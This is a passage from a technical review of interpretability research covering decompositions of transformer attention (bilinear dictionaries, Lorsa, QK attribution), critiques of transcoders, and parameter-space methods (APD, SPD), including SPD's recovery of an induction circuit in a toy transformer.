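Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied how queries and keys determine attention scores, which the earlier work had left out. They saw two reasons not to train one SAE on queries and another on keys. First, two separate lists of features would not show which query features respond to which key features. Second, much of the variation in queries and keys affects only low scores, which the softmax turns into weights near 0, so an SAE would use much of its capacity on differences that barely affect attention.

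Their method has two stages. In the first, two dictionaries read the residual stream, and one produces queries while the other produces keys. The main training target is the attention pattern, with extra terms that keep the reconstructed queries and keys close to the real ones. The second stage finds the pairs that matter. For head $h$, let $M^h_{ac}$ be the amount that query feature $a$ and key feature $c$ add to the score when both are active at strength 1. Training then learns a mask $m^h_{ac}$ for each pair, and the score becomes

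$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} f_a(x_i)\; m^h_{ac} M^h_{ac}\; g_c(x_j),$$

where $f_a$ and $g_c$ are the query and key activations. A penalty pushes masks to 0 unless the pattern depends on them.

Wynroe and Sharkey applied this to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary and 14 to 20 active at a time. With 12 heads, that gives about 69 million possible entries. Masking left between 25,000 and 51,000 of them, a reduction of more than 99.9%, while preserving almost all of the model's performance. However, between 80% and 95% of the features in both dictionaries never activated after training, so at most a fifth of the features on each side are in use and at most 4% of the pairs can ever contribute. These dead features therefore account for at least 96% of the reduction, and masking for the rest.

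The surviving pairs made sense in a known case. For name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7, the most active pair had a key feature that responds to names. Other query features, including one for titles that normally come before a name, also led heads to attend to this key feature, though to differing degrees. The researchers suggest that "name moving" may be several tasks shared between heads, which might explain why the model has so many similar-looking name movers. They also found a query feature that was active on a large share of tokens and drew attention to the marker at the start of the text, where heads often attend when they are otherwise inactive. But many other features and pairs remained opaque, and the method has to build the full table of pairs before reducing it, which could take a lot of computation in larger models.

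### Replacing heads with thousands of smaller ones

Both of those methods keep the original heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, suspected that superposition was the reason why heads mix and share jobs, and they trained a replacement for the whole attention layer, called Lorsa. It has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. At position $i$, head $h$ computes a single number,

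$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j),$$

and writes $z_i^h$ times its output direction $w_o^h$. Only the $K$ heads with the largest values contribute at each position. Training minimises the error in predicting the original layer's output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
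| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Weights per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 and 18 million | 64 and 512 million |

About a quarter of the Lorsa heads matched work spread over several original heads. One of these predicts "you" after a word that "you" followed earlier in the text, and its work was split almost equally between two induction heads in layer 5 of Pythia. In automated tests of how well descriptions predict activity, Lorsa heads scored higher than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

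In one arithmetic example, Llama 3.1 8B is given "36+62=", and three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits 4, 5 and 6, and the third to last digits 6, 7 and 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way.

Lorsa divides the OV side much more finely than the QK side. Ideally, each small head would also have its own very simple QK circuit, but performance dropped when He and colleagues reduced the size of the queries and keys. They kept the queries and keys at full size and limited the number of weights by sharing them across groups of 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Each group is then close to an ordinary head with a sparse output, so explaining why it attends to a given position is nearly as hard as before. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive. Early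 attempts to find heads that work together through their queries or keys failed, which is a serious gap because induction depends on heads working together in this way.

### Expanding attention scores into pairs of features

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had run into the same problem with a different method. Earlier in 2025, they introduced a form of attribution graph that shows how strongly the active transcoder features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To keep these influences linear, they held attention patterns constant, which left out the main part of the computation for some prompts. Given a sentence about "Aunt Sally" that ends in a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph had an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. On a multiple-choice question, it had an arrow from option "B" to the answer "B". The arrows were correct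 but didn't explain how the model picked that name or option over the others.

Kamath and colleagues added the missing information with a method they call QK attribution. It builds on the bilinear form of the attention score and works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. This gives $x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\,d_a + b + \varepsilon_i$ at each position, where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.
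2. Find the heads responsible for an arrow in the graph. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer at position $i$, the contribution of head $h$ is $f_s(x_j)\, f_t(x_i)\,(d_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, d_s)\, A^h_{ij}$.
3. For those heads, substitute the sums from step 1 into both sides of the attention score and multiply out:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,c} f_a(x_i)\, f_c(x_j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

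4. Sort the terms by size and read off the pairs of features that contribute most.

In the toy head for "old dog", the whole score of 2 would come from one term that pairs the noun feature at "dog" with the adjective feature at "old".

Step 2 is the reason for having an SAE at every layer, because information can pass between distant layers through many chains of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are $13^5$ routes through five layers, or about 371,000. SAEs between layers reduce every arrow to a single layer, where one can list the heads. The drawback is that influences through the MLPs, which were linear in the transcoder graphs, are now nonlinear, so they may hold only for the specific prompt.

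Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks a simple fact. The model answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when "yellow" is replaced with "red". They found no clear evidence of the expected mechanism, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. Features at "banana" fed the answer in both cases, but they were too similar to explain the difference. Instead, the information passed through different attention heads, which the researchers call concordance heads in the yellow case and discordance heads in the red case.

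In the QK attributions, pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse. The heads therefore made the comparison through where they attended. An intervention tested this by suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted as predicted, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to help the model check whether 18+5=23, so their role may not be limited to colours.

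Several problems remain. The SAE's errors appear in the graphs as nodes that nobody can interpret. In the multiple-choice example, QK attribution showed that heads attend to the right option because of "correct answer" features there, but error nodes hid much of where those features came from. Each attention score also splits into many products. If 20 features are active at each of two positions, adding the constant and the error gives 22 terms on each side, and so 484 products for one head and one pair of positions. In a version of the aunt prompt with the name "Mary Sue", at least two kinds of pairing contributed to the same score, and the researchers call even that account a dramatic oversimplification. Competition between positions in the softmax still needs manual inspection.

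QK attribution also doesn't divide a head's $W_{QK}$ into separate mechanisms. It lists the feature pairs that pass through the matrix on one prompt, and the researchers don't expect the roles they assign to heads to hold on all other text. Self-repair, in which other heads adjust their attention after an intervention, complicates the tests. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to change the behaviour, but on fewer than half as many when they prevented this adjustment. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide the space shared by queries and keys into interpretable low-rank parts.

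### Objections to activation dictionaries

One objection is that a transcoder or a Lorsa layer is a different function from the layer it replaces. Training makes its outputs similar on ordinary text, but it may compute them differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this by comparing Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between transcoder and MLP Jacobians was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of it came from "neuron features", which closely match a single MLP neuron. The other features alone reached only about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLP with its most active neurons and one trained linear correction. This reproduced the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did but preserved the model's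 predictions better, so part of what transcoders learn may have little to do with the model's behaviour.

The same paper contains the best evidence for transcoders. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the feature chosen to detect each phrase responded most strongly to that phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. In another case, three polysemantic neurons were active for the colour red, while the transcoder combined neurons into a clean "red" feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these features. They also acknowledge that Jacobians measure the response only to small changes, not to larger interventions.

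This objection largely doesn't apply to QK attribution, which uses SAEs only to describe the residual stream and takes the matrix between the features from the model itself. It does apply to Lorsa, whose QK circuits are not just copies of the original model's, according to He and colleagues. A Lorsa head could therefore attend to a token for a reason that plays no part in the original model.

Another objection is feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for each day of the week is the sum of a shared "weekday" direction and a direction for the specific day, both of length 1 and perpendicular. Representing Monday with these two features adds 2 to the penalty. A single "Monday" feature along the sum adds only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and also leaves no error. A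 dictionary with room for one entry would learn something close to the shared direction, but one with room for seven can lower the penalty by learning each day separately, and then no feature represents weekdays in general. A related problem, feature absorption, occurs when a broad feature survives but fails to activate in cases that a narrow one covers.

The number of parts that circuit analysis finds depends partly on the dictionary's size, and one mechanism can appear as many features. A single induction head, for example, can work for any repeated token, but Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this particular token comes next by induction". These features describe the outputs accurately but do not show that one mechanism produces many of them.

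Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, did not see feature splitting or absorption in their transcoders by default, although some changes to training could cause them. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that appeared in both. Increasing the dictionary from about 32,000 features to a million raised that count only from 9,800 to 22,000, and about half of the 22,000 were neuron features. Most of the additional features therefore depended on the random start, which makes it doubtful that they are parts of the model itself.

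The last objection is that a feature is a direction in activation space, and knowing the direction doesn't reveal which weights produced it. One partial answer is that if a transcoder feature matches a neuron, that neuron's weights are the obvious candidate. Such features make up more than half of all feature activations in the late layers of many transcoders. Another partial answer comes from bilinear MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of the input and use no other nonlinearity. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows how to work out from the weights of these MLPs how input features combine into output features. One small circuit found this way reverses the sentiment of the word after "not". The method requires a model with bilinear layers.

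Attention features have no corresponding neurons. The slices of an attention-output feature show which heads write it, and step 2 of QK attribution shows which heads carry it between positions, but both identify only whole heads. Since most heads seem to do several jobs, this doesn't show which part of a head's matrices writes or carries the feature.

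## The first methods that split weights, 2025

Splitting the weights themselves could answer that question. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the first methods that learn such a split for a whole network. They tested the methods mostly on toy models, which were small enough that the researchers thought they knew the correct split in advance.

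### From activations to parameters

A network's parameter vector is a list of all its weights. A parameter component is a vector of the same length, and adding several components gives a new set of weights. A component can be zero almost everywhere, or it can involve several heads and layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They suggest that a single component may hold this fact, even if it is spread over many layers. Changing the weights along that component should change the output when the model uses the fact, and removing the component should make no difference on any other input.

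SAEs and parameter methods both aim for short descriptions. But Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, points out in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that parameters are closer to the computation itself, while activations are its results.

The researchers also hoped to avoid feature splitting. Goodfire notes that it keeps SAEs from converging on one set of features as they get larger. *Making Sense of Parameter Space Decomposition* (2025), an explainer for newcomers, illustrates the alternative with a model that stores the time of day as an angle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. The model adds three hours by rotating the hand 45 degrees. A transcoder would need a separate feature for each time of day, but the weights contain only one rotation. That rotation is a rank-two matrix, so it can be written as a sum of two rank-one pieces.

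### Four requirements

There are infinitely many ways to write a parameter vector as a sum, so researchers need criteria for choosing one. Those of Braun and colleagues amount to four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the model's weights.
2. The model needs only a few of them on any one input.
3. One can ablate the others, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
4. Each part is simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers.

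Braun and colleagues call the first requirement faithfulness, but it is stricter than circuit faithfulness. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a circuit could match the model's outputs without being made of the model's weights.

The third requirement is what researchers now call mechanistic faithfulness. Let $\theta^*$ be the target model's parameter vector, $P_c$ the parts, and $f(x \mid \theta)$ the output on input $x$ with parameters $\theta$. An explanation of the output on $x$ is mechanistically faithful if

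$$f\Bigl(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c m_c P_c\Bigr) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*)$$

for every set of masks in which $m_c = 1$ for the important parts and $m_c$ is anywhere from 0 to 1 for the rest.

A model with a single weight shows why partial ablation is necessary. Suppose the weight is 1, so the output equals the input, and someone splits it into 1, 1 and −1, claiming that the first part handles positive inputs, the second handles negative inputs, and the third does nothing. The parts add up to the weight, and for each input, one part alone gives the right output. But partial ablation shows that the split is meaningless. On a positive input, keeping the first part and half of the second makes the weight 1.5, so the output is wrong. Braun and colleagues describe a larger version of this trick, in which a decomposition consists of unrelated expert networks plus one leftover component that makes the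 parts sum to the original weights.

However, a mechanistically faithful explanation can still be incomplete. If a model has two routes to the same answer, ablating the second in any way doesn't change the answer as long as the first stays intact, so the second counts as unimportant. The requirement that few parts be needed also favours leaving it out. An explanation can therefore meet all four requirements and still miss a backup mechanism. The explainer lists redundant modules among its open questions.

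### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Apollo's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a fixed number of components, each as long as the whole parameter vector. Each training step has four parts:

1. Add up all the components and penalise the squared difference from the target model's weights.
2. Run the target model on a batch of inputs and estimate how much each component matters to each output.
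3. Keep only the components with the highest estimates, run the model with their sum as its weights, and penalise any difference from the original output. The number kept, $k$ per input on average, is set in advance.
4. Penalise the complexity of the components that were kept, using the sum of their singular values raised to a power below 1. This favours low rank. With a power of one half, for example, two singular values of 1 cost 2, while a single one of 1.41 costs only 1.19.

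The estimate in the second part, called a gradient attribution, is

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\bigl(\nabla_\theta f_o(x \mid \theta^*) \cdot P_c\bigr)^2},$$

where $f_o$ is one of the model's $d$ outputs. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_o$ describes how that output responds to tiny changes in each weight, and the formula extrapolates from this to removing the whole component.

Extrapolation can greatly underestimate a component's importance in attention layers. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with scores of 10 and 0. Removing a component responsible for the whole score of 10 would lower the first position's attention weight from nearly 1 to 0.5, so the component is clearly important. But the softmax is almost flat at the original scores, so the extrapolated drop is only about 0.0005. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can fail in this way.

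APD found roughly the right components in its toy models. The first model was Elhage and colleagues' network, which stores five features in two dimensions. The learned directions were almost identical to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the components were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that this shrinkage comes from the complexity penalty, which conflicts with accurate reconstruction.

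The second toy model computes $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs but has only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD learned a component for each function. Braun and colleagues tested these components by ablating half of them at random. The output changed little when they spared the components for the active inputs, and much more when they didn't. However, some components also computed part of a second function. This happened more often when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers.

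APD used too much memory and was too sensitive to its settings for larger models. Every component takes as much memory as the target model. For a single 768-by-768 matrix, a component needs 589,824 numbers, while a rank-one piece needs 1,536. The results also depended heavily on $k$. In the 100-function model, where one input was active on average, setting $k$ to 1.28 left room for extra components, and APD spread some functions over several. Setting it to 1 made more components combine two functions. For a language model, researchers would usually not know what value to choose. Braun and colleagues also tried a hand-written network in which each neuron served one function, and small changes in the settings gave very different results. They describe the decomposition they present as cherry-picked from many runs.

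In April 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey introduced a rival method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. It takes the gradients of a loss that compares the model's output with a reference output, and looks for low-rank directions in parameter space that can reconstruct them, using only some of the directions for each sample. The method recovered the known parts of several toy models almost perfectly, and they also applied it to a real transformer and an image network. But it still relies on gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes to the weights.

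### Stochastic parameter decomposition

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both the large components and the gradient estimates. Their method, known as SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. Unlike singular vectors, these directions need not be perpendicular, and the number of subcomponents $C$ can be larger than the rank of the matrix. Subcomponents that are important on the same inputs can later be grouped into a parameter component that has a higher rank or spans several matrices.

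Every subcomponent also has a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that it can't be ablated on this input, and 0 means that it can be removed completely. With a value of 0.3, one should be able to scale it down to any level from 1 to 0.3. During training, SPD draws a random number $r_c$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and calculates its mask:

$$m_c(x) = g_c(x) + \bigl(1 - g_c(x)\bigr)\,r_c$$

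The masked matrix is $W'(x) = \sum_c m_c(x)\, u_c v_c^\top$. Important subcomponents stay at full strength, while unimportant ones vary at random. Ideally, the output would be the same for every set of random numbers. There are infinitely many sets, so Bushnaq and colleagues sampled them during training and found that one sample per step was enough.

Training minimises the sum of three kinds of loss, each with its own weighting:

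- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the target model's weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
- The reconstruction loss is the difference between the outputs of the target model and the randomly masked model. A second version masks only one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.
- The minimality loss is $\sum_c g_c(x)^p$, summed over all the matrices, which encourages low causal importance. The power $p$ is a setting.

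Splitting one subcomponent into two identical halves would double its minimality loss in SPD, because the model would still need both halves at full strength and each would have an importance of 1. In an SAE that penalizes squared activations, replacing one feature of activation 1 with two of 0.5 would instead halve the penalty, from 1 to 0.5. The minimality loss also does not penalize the size of the weights, so it avoids the shrinkage that APD's complexity penalty seems to cause.

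SPD predicts each subcomponent's causal importance with its own very small neural network. The network's only input is $v_c \cdot a$, where $a$ is the activation vector entering the matrix, so the prediction depends on how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in $a$. If the predicted importance is too low, random masking damages the output, and the reconstruction loss pushes the prediction up. If the prediction is higher than necessary, the minimality loss pushes it down.

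Bushnaq and colleagues learn these values because measuring them directly would be intractable. Even with only 20 subcomponents and no partial ablations, there are more than a million combinations to test for every input. Testing each subcomponent separately would not be enough, because whether one can be ablated may depend on whether others are ablated too. The subcomponents also change throughout training, so any measurements would soon be out of date.

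However, the predictions can be wrong, particularly in attention layers. In the explainer's example, a query subcomponent has no effect if no key in the text matches it, so it should count as unimportant. But the small network that predicts its importance receives only the activation at the query's position, not the keys. It would have to rate the subcomponent as important whenever a match is possible. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using information from the whole network instead. According to the explainer, a more powerful predictor poses little danger because random masking prevents it from performing the model's computation.

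Without random masking, the predictor could make a false decomposition score well. Suppose a two-by-two identity matrix passes on five features arranged as a pentagon, with unit directions $w_1$ to $w_5$. A correct decomposition needs two rank-one pieces for almost every input. A false one could have five pieces, $w_c w_c^\top$, and switch on only the piece for the current feature, which would return that feature unchanged. The five pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity, so the decomposition would also need filler pieces that add up to −1.5 times the identity and are never marked as important. This would satisfy the faithfulness loss and need only one active piece per feature. Random masks would switch on the other four pieces and the filler by varying amounts. The output for one feature would then be right on average, but a single draw could give anything from −0.5 to 2.5 times the correct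 value, and these errors would add to the reconstruction loss.

### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest test of SPD was the five-feature model that APD had already decomposed. The model maps five inputs to two dimensions with a matrix $W$, then maps them back and applies a bias and a ReLU:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one corner of the pentagon. The expected decomposition has five subcomponents, each reading one input and writing the matching corner.

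Suppose only the first input is active. In the step down to two dimensions, the other four subcomponents have inputs of zero, so ablating them changes nothing. In the step back up, they receive some interference, but the bias and the ReLU remove it, as they did in the SAE encoder for five features in a pentagon. Scaling the four subcomponents down by any amount doesn't change the output, so their causal importance can be 0.

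Because $W$ has rank two, it could be split into two subcomponents instead of five, but almost any active input would then need both. In these experiments, each input had a 5% chance of being active, so the five-subcomponent version uses an average of 0.25 subcomponents per example, compared with up to 0.45 for the two-subcomponent version. The minimality loss favours the larger decomposition because it depends on the number of subcomponents in use, not the total.

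Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for $W$. Five learned the five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing because random masking turns any unnecessary weight into noise. Different random starting values gave the same result. The table compares the two methods on this model and on a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. A length ratio below 1 means the learned columns are shorter than the true ones.

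| Model | APD similarity | APD length ratio | SPD similarity | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

### Other toy models and their problems

To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the middle of both models. APD failed on these models, but SPD again found one subcomponent per feature in $W$. SPD also split the identity matrix into as many subcomponents as its rank, two in the small model and ten in the large one, although more were available. These subcomponents have no individual meaning, since an identity matrix can be split in many equivalent ways. They are important on nearly all inputs, so it makes sense to group them into one component.

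The results for the 100-function model are harder to judge. In the matrix that feeds the neurons, SPD found one subcomponent per function, but the researchers had given it exactly 100 subcomponents, so this run doesn't show that SPD can find the right number. In the matrix that reads from the neurons, SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, which suggests a single component of rank 50. APD had instead split that matrix into about 100 components, one for each function.

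Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poorly chosen $k$. They point to SPD's cleaner reconstruction and its agreement with unpublished theory. But they were originally unsure which answer was correct, so for this matrix there was no known answer to check against. SPD's answer also depends on the weight given to the minimality loss. With too much weight, SPD split the second matrix into roughly one piece per function, much as APD had. With too little, several subcomponents in the first matrix served the same function.

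For models whose mechanisms are unknown, they suggest inserting a known one, such as an identity matrix, and adjusting SPD's settings until the method recovers it. This is a sensible check, but settings that recover an identity matrix might not suit the rest of the model.

They also tested models with neurons spread over two and three layers. SPD found subcomponents for each function in every layer, while APD couldn't decompose the three-layer model. But the results varied with the random starting values, and in the two-layer model the subcomponents' effects were slightly too large for reasons the researchers don't understand. None of these toy models contains attention. SPD also has no procedure for grouping subcomponents when the correct grouping is unknown. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey write that fully decomposing large models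 still takes a lot of compute and is risky, and they propose decomposing only the parts that process selected inputs.

### Does a network have one true set of mechanisms?

Both methods assume that a network has mechanisms to find, though Braun and colleagues phrase this conditionally. Both also assume that the mechanisms add up linearly in the weights, so that removing some does not disturb the others. Theoretical constructions for computing in superposition have this property, at least approximately, but whether trained networks have it is an empirical question.

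Sharkey seems to doubt that there is a single right answer. According to the notes for his interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, "Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms", no decomposition is objectively right, because each one divides a continuous object into discrete parts. This applies to parameter decomposition as much as to SAEs.

The theory behind APD offers a concrete example. Braun and colleagues define the best decomposition as the one with the shortest description of the components in use. For each active component, the description costs

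$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{rank}(P_c) + \log_2 C \ \text{bits},$$

where $\log_2 C$ is the cost of naming one of $C$ components and $\alpha$ is the number of bits spent on each rank. Take $C = 1{,}024$ and $\alpha = 8$. Two rank-one components that are active together cost 36 bits, while a merged component costs 26. But when only one of them is needed, it costs 18 bits by itself and the merged component still costs 26. Merging therefore pays only if both are needed in more than 44% of the cases in which either is. With $\alpha = 20$, the threshold rises to 67%. Two pieces that work together half the time would count as one mechanism under the first setting and as two under the second, although the network is the same.

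The formula is also open to dispute. One participant in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under *attribution based parameter decomposition*, doubted that minimising this description should constrain the components at all. If a rank-two component always switches on as a whole, a single number could record how strongly it is active, so it isn't obvious why the formula should count two.

Rank is defined separately for each matrix, so the same computation can count as more complex when a network spreads it over two layers than when it fits in one. Braun and colleagues consider this a flaw. According to the explainer, ablation may also be unable to separate any core mechanisms that are active on every input.

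There is a case for continuing with parameter decomposition even if no single decomposition is the correct one. The explainer argues that the method makes precise claims about what a network will do, so when a prediction fails, it should be fairly easy to find out where. It also predicts that larger mechanisms, such as planning, will need explanations at a higher level than rank-one matrices. A decomposition could still be useful, provided that its predictions hold and that repeated runs agree on the parts that matter. SPD met the second condition on the five-feature model but not reliably on the deeper models.

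## An induction circuit recovered from weights, November 2025

Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, were the first to apply SPD to attention layers. They began with a tiny transformer trained on induction, a task whose mechanism researchers already understood, and then tried SPD on GPT-2 small with two sentences.

### The two-step circuit

Induction means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If "kite" followed "red" earlier and "red" appears again, an induction circuit makes "kite" more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule as $A\,B \ldots A \to B$. The rule applies to any $A$ and $B$, so the model doesn't need to have memorised the pair.

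In the sequence "red kite flew red", the circuit works as follows:

1. **Previous-token step.** In the first layer, a head at "kite" attends one position back and copies information about "red" into the residual stream. The stream at "kite" now holds both the current token and the one before it.
2. **Match-and-copy step.** In the second layer, a head at the final "red" looks for a position whose previous token was "red". It finds "kite", attends to it and copies "kite" to the final position, which raises the logit for "kite".

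The head in the second step is the induction head. It relies on key composition, because the earlier head changes the keys it reads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that a single layer isn't enough, because "kite" and the final "red" share no information at the start. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) adds that presumably neither head helps much with prediction without the other.

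### Causal importance that depends on other tokens

The original SPD predicted a subcomponent's causal importance from the activation at one position. Christensen and Riggs illustrate the problem with the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". At "manager", the second "bank" is probably more useful than the first. But both can enter a value matrix as the same vector, and a function that receives only that vector has to give them the same importance, which would be wrong for one of them.

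Queries and keys are less of a problem in models that add a position vector to each token, because the two "banks" then differ slightly before they reach the matrices. RoPE applies position information only after the query and key matrices, so the importance function can't use it there either.

Christensen and Riggs therefore put a small attention network, with one layer and one head, before the importance function. For position $n$ and subcomponent $c$, the calculation is

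$$\bar{x}_n = \left[\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_n K^\top + r_n}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V \,;\; x_n\right], \qquad g_{c,n} = \sigma\bigl(\gamma_c(\bar{x}_n)\bigr).$$

Here $x_n$ is the activation entering the target model's matrix. The query $q_n$, keys $K$ and values $V$ belong to the small network, not to the target model, and the values include learned position information. $r_n$ contains learned terms for the distances between tokens. These terms cover both directions, which matters in the example because a later word distinguishes the two "banks". The semicolon means that the result is joined to $x_n$, so the function still receives the original activation. Each subcomponent has its own MLP $\gamma_c$ to predict its importance, which $\sigma$ limits to between 0 and 1.

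This extra attention slows training, especially on long sequences. In the induction experiment, it reduced the speed from 12 or 13 steps per second to 10 on 64-token sequences, and from 9 or 10 to 6 on 1,024-token sequences.

Later researchers kept the idea but made the network larger. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) used an eight-layer bidirectional transformer that predicts the importance of every subcomponent in the model at once. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes transformers with four or five layers for the same purpose, trained on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b.

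### What SPD found in the toy model

The toy transformer has two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs and a 16-dimensional residual stream. Its sequences contain 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special token appears once at a random position ($s_1$) and again at the end ($s_2$). At $s_2$, the model has to predict $m$, the token that followed $s_1$. Christensen and Riggs trained and decomposed the model using only this final prediction.

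SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents per matrix. The table gives the average number that were causally important at each position and the number of different subcomponents in use.

| Matrix | At $s_1$ | At $m$ | At $s_2$ | At a random position | Different subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| First-layer key | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 | 1 |
| First-layer value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
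| Second-layer query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-layer key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-layer value | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The positions match the expected circuit almost exactly. In the first layer, the query matters at $m$, and the key and value matter at $s_1$, so $m$ collects information from the token before it. In the second layer, the query matters at $s_2$, and the key and value matter at $m$, so the final position retrieves the answer. Christensen and Riggs report no subcomponents for output matrices. A model with one head per layer doesn't need a separate output matrix, but if this model has output matrices, the results cover only half of each OV circuit.

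Christensen and Riggs concluded that the first-layer key matrix aligns each token with the position that comes next, and an intervention supports this interpretation of the first step. When they computed the query at $m$ without position information, attention from $m$ to $s_1$ fell from 1.0 to 0.0941, even though the key at $s_1$ kept its position information. The head therefore doesn't attend to $s_1$ just because $s_1$ is the special token.

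The second step is simpler than in general induction, though. With one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, an attention score is a number from the query position multiplied by a number from the key position. A positive query number always favours the largest key number, and a negative one always favours the smallest, so the product can't match every token in a vocabulary with itself. This is enough for the toy model because the special token $s$ is apparently the same in every sequence, so the model only has to recognise "the token after $s$".

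Muşat and colleagues show what the weights look like when a model has to match many different tokens. They also trained a transformer with two attention-only layers and one head per layer, but on lists of items and labels, with a vocabulary of 32 tokens. When they expressed the first layer's QK circuit in terms of positions, the large entries lay just off the diagonal, so each position attended to the one before it. In the second layer, the large entries lay on the diagonal of the matrix that compares the current token with the token the first head had retrieved. A diagonal that covers many tokens is far from rank one, so decomposing it would require many more query and key subcomponents. Christensen and Riggs' result therefore confirms that SPD can find the two steps, but it doesn't test SPD on a general matching mechanism.

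Copying required several subcomponents. Christensen and Riggs believe this is because the final position has to distinguish $m$ from every other token in the vocabulary, which one direction can't do reliably. About five of the 11 value subcomponents were important for a given $m$. There are 462 ways to choose five subcomponents from 11, so different tokens could use different combinations. This is much more compact than having a separate feature for each copied token, as the sparse dictionaries for GPT-2 small often did. But SPD still split copying, which is arguably one mechanism, into 11 subcomponents.

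Christensen and Riggs connected the pieces into a circuit manually by comparing the positions in the table with the mechanism they expected. Bushnaq and colleagues later introduced an automatic way to group subcomponents based on which ones are important at the same position. They warn that it could miss induction, where a query and key may never be important at the same position. In the table, for example, the second-layer query matters only at $s_2$ and the second-layer key only at $m$.

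### How closely the pieces reproduce the toy model

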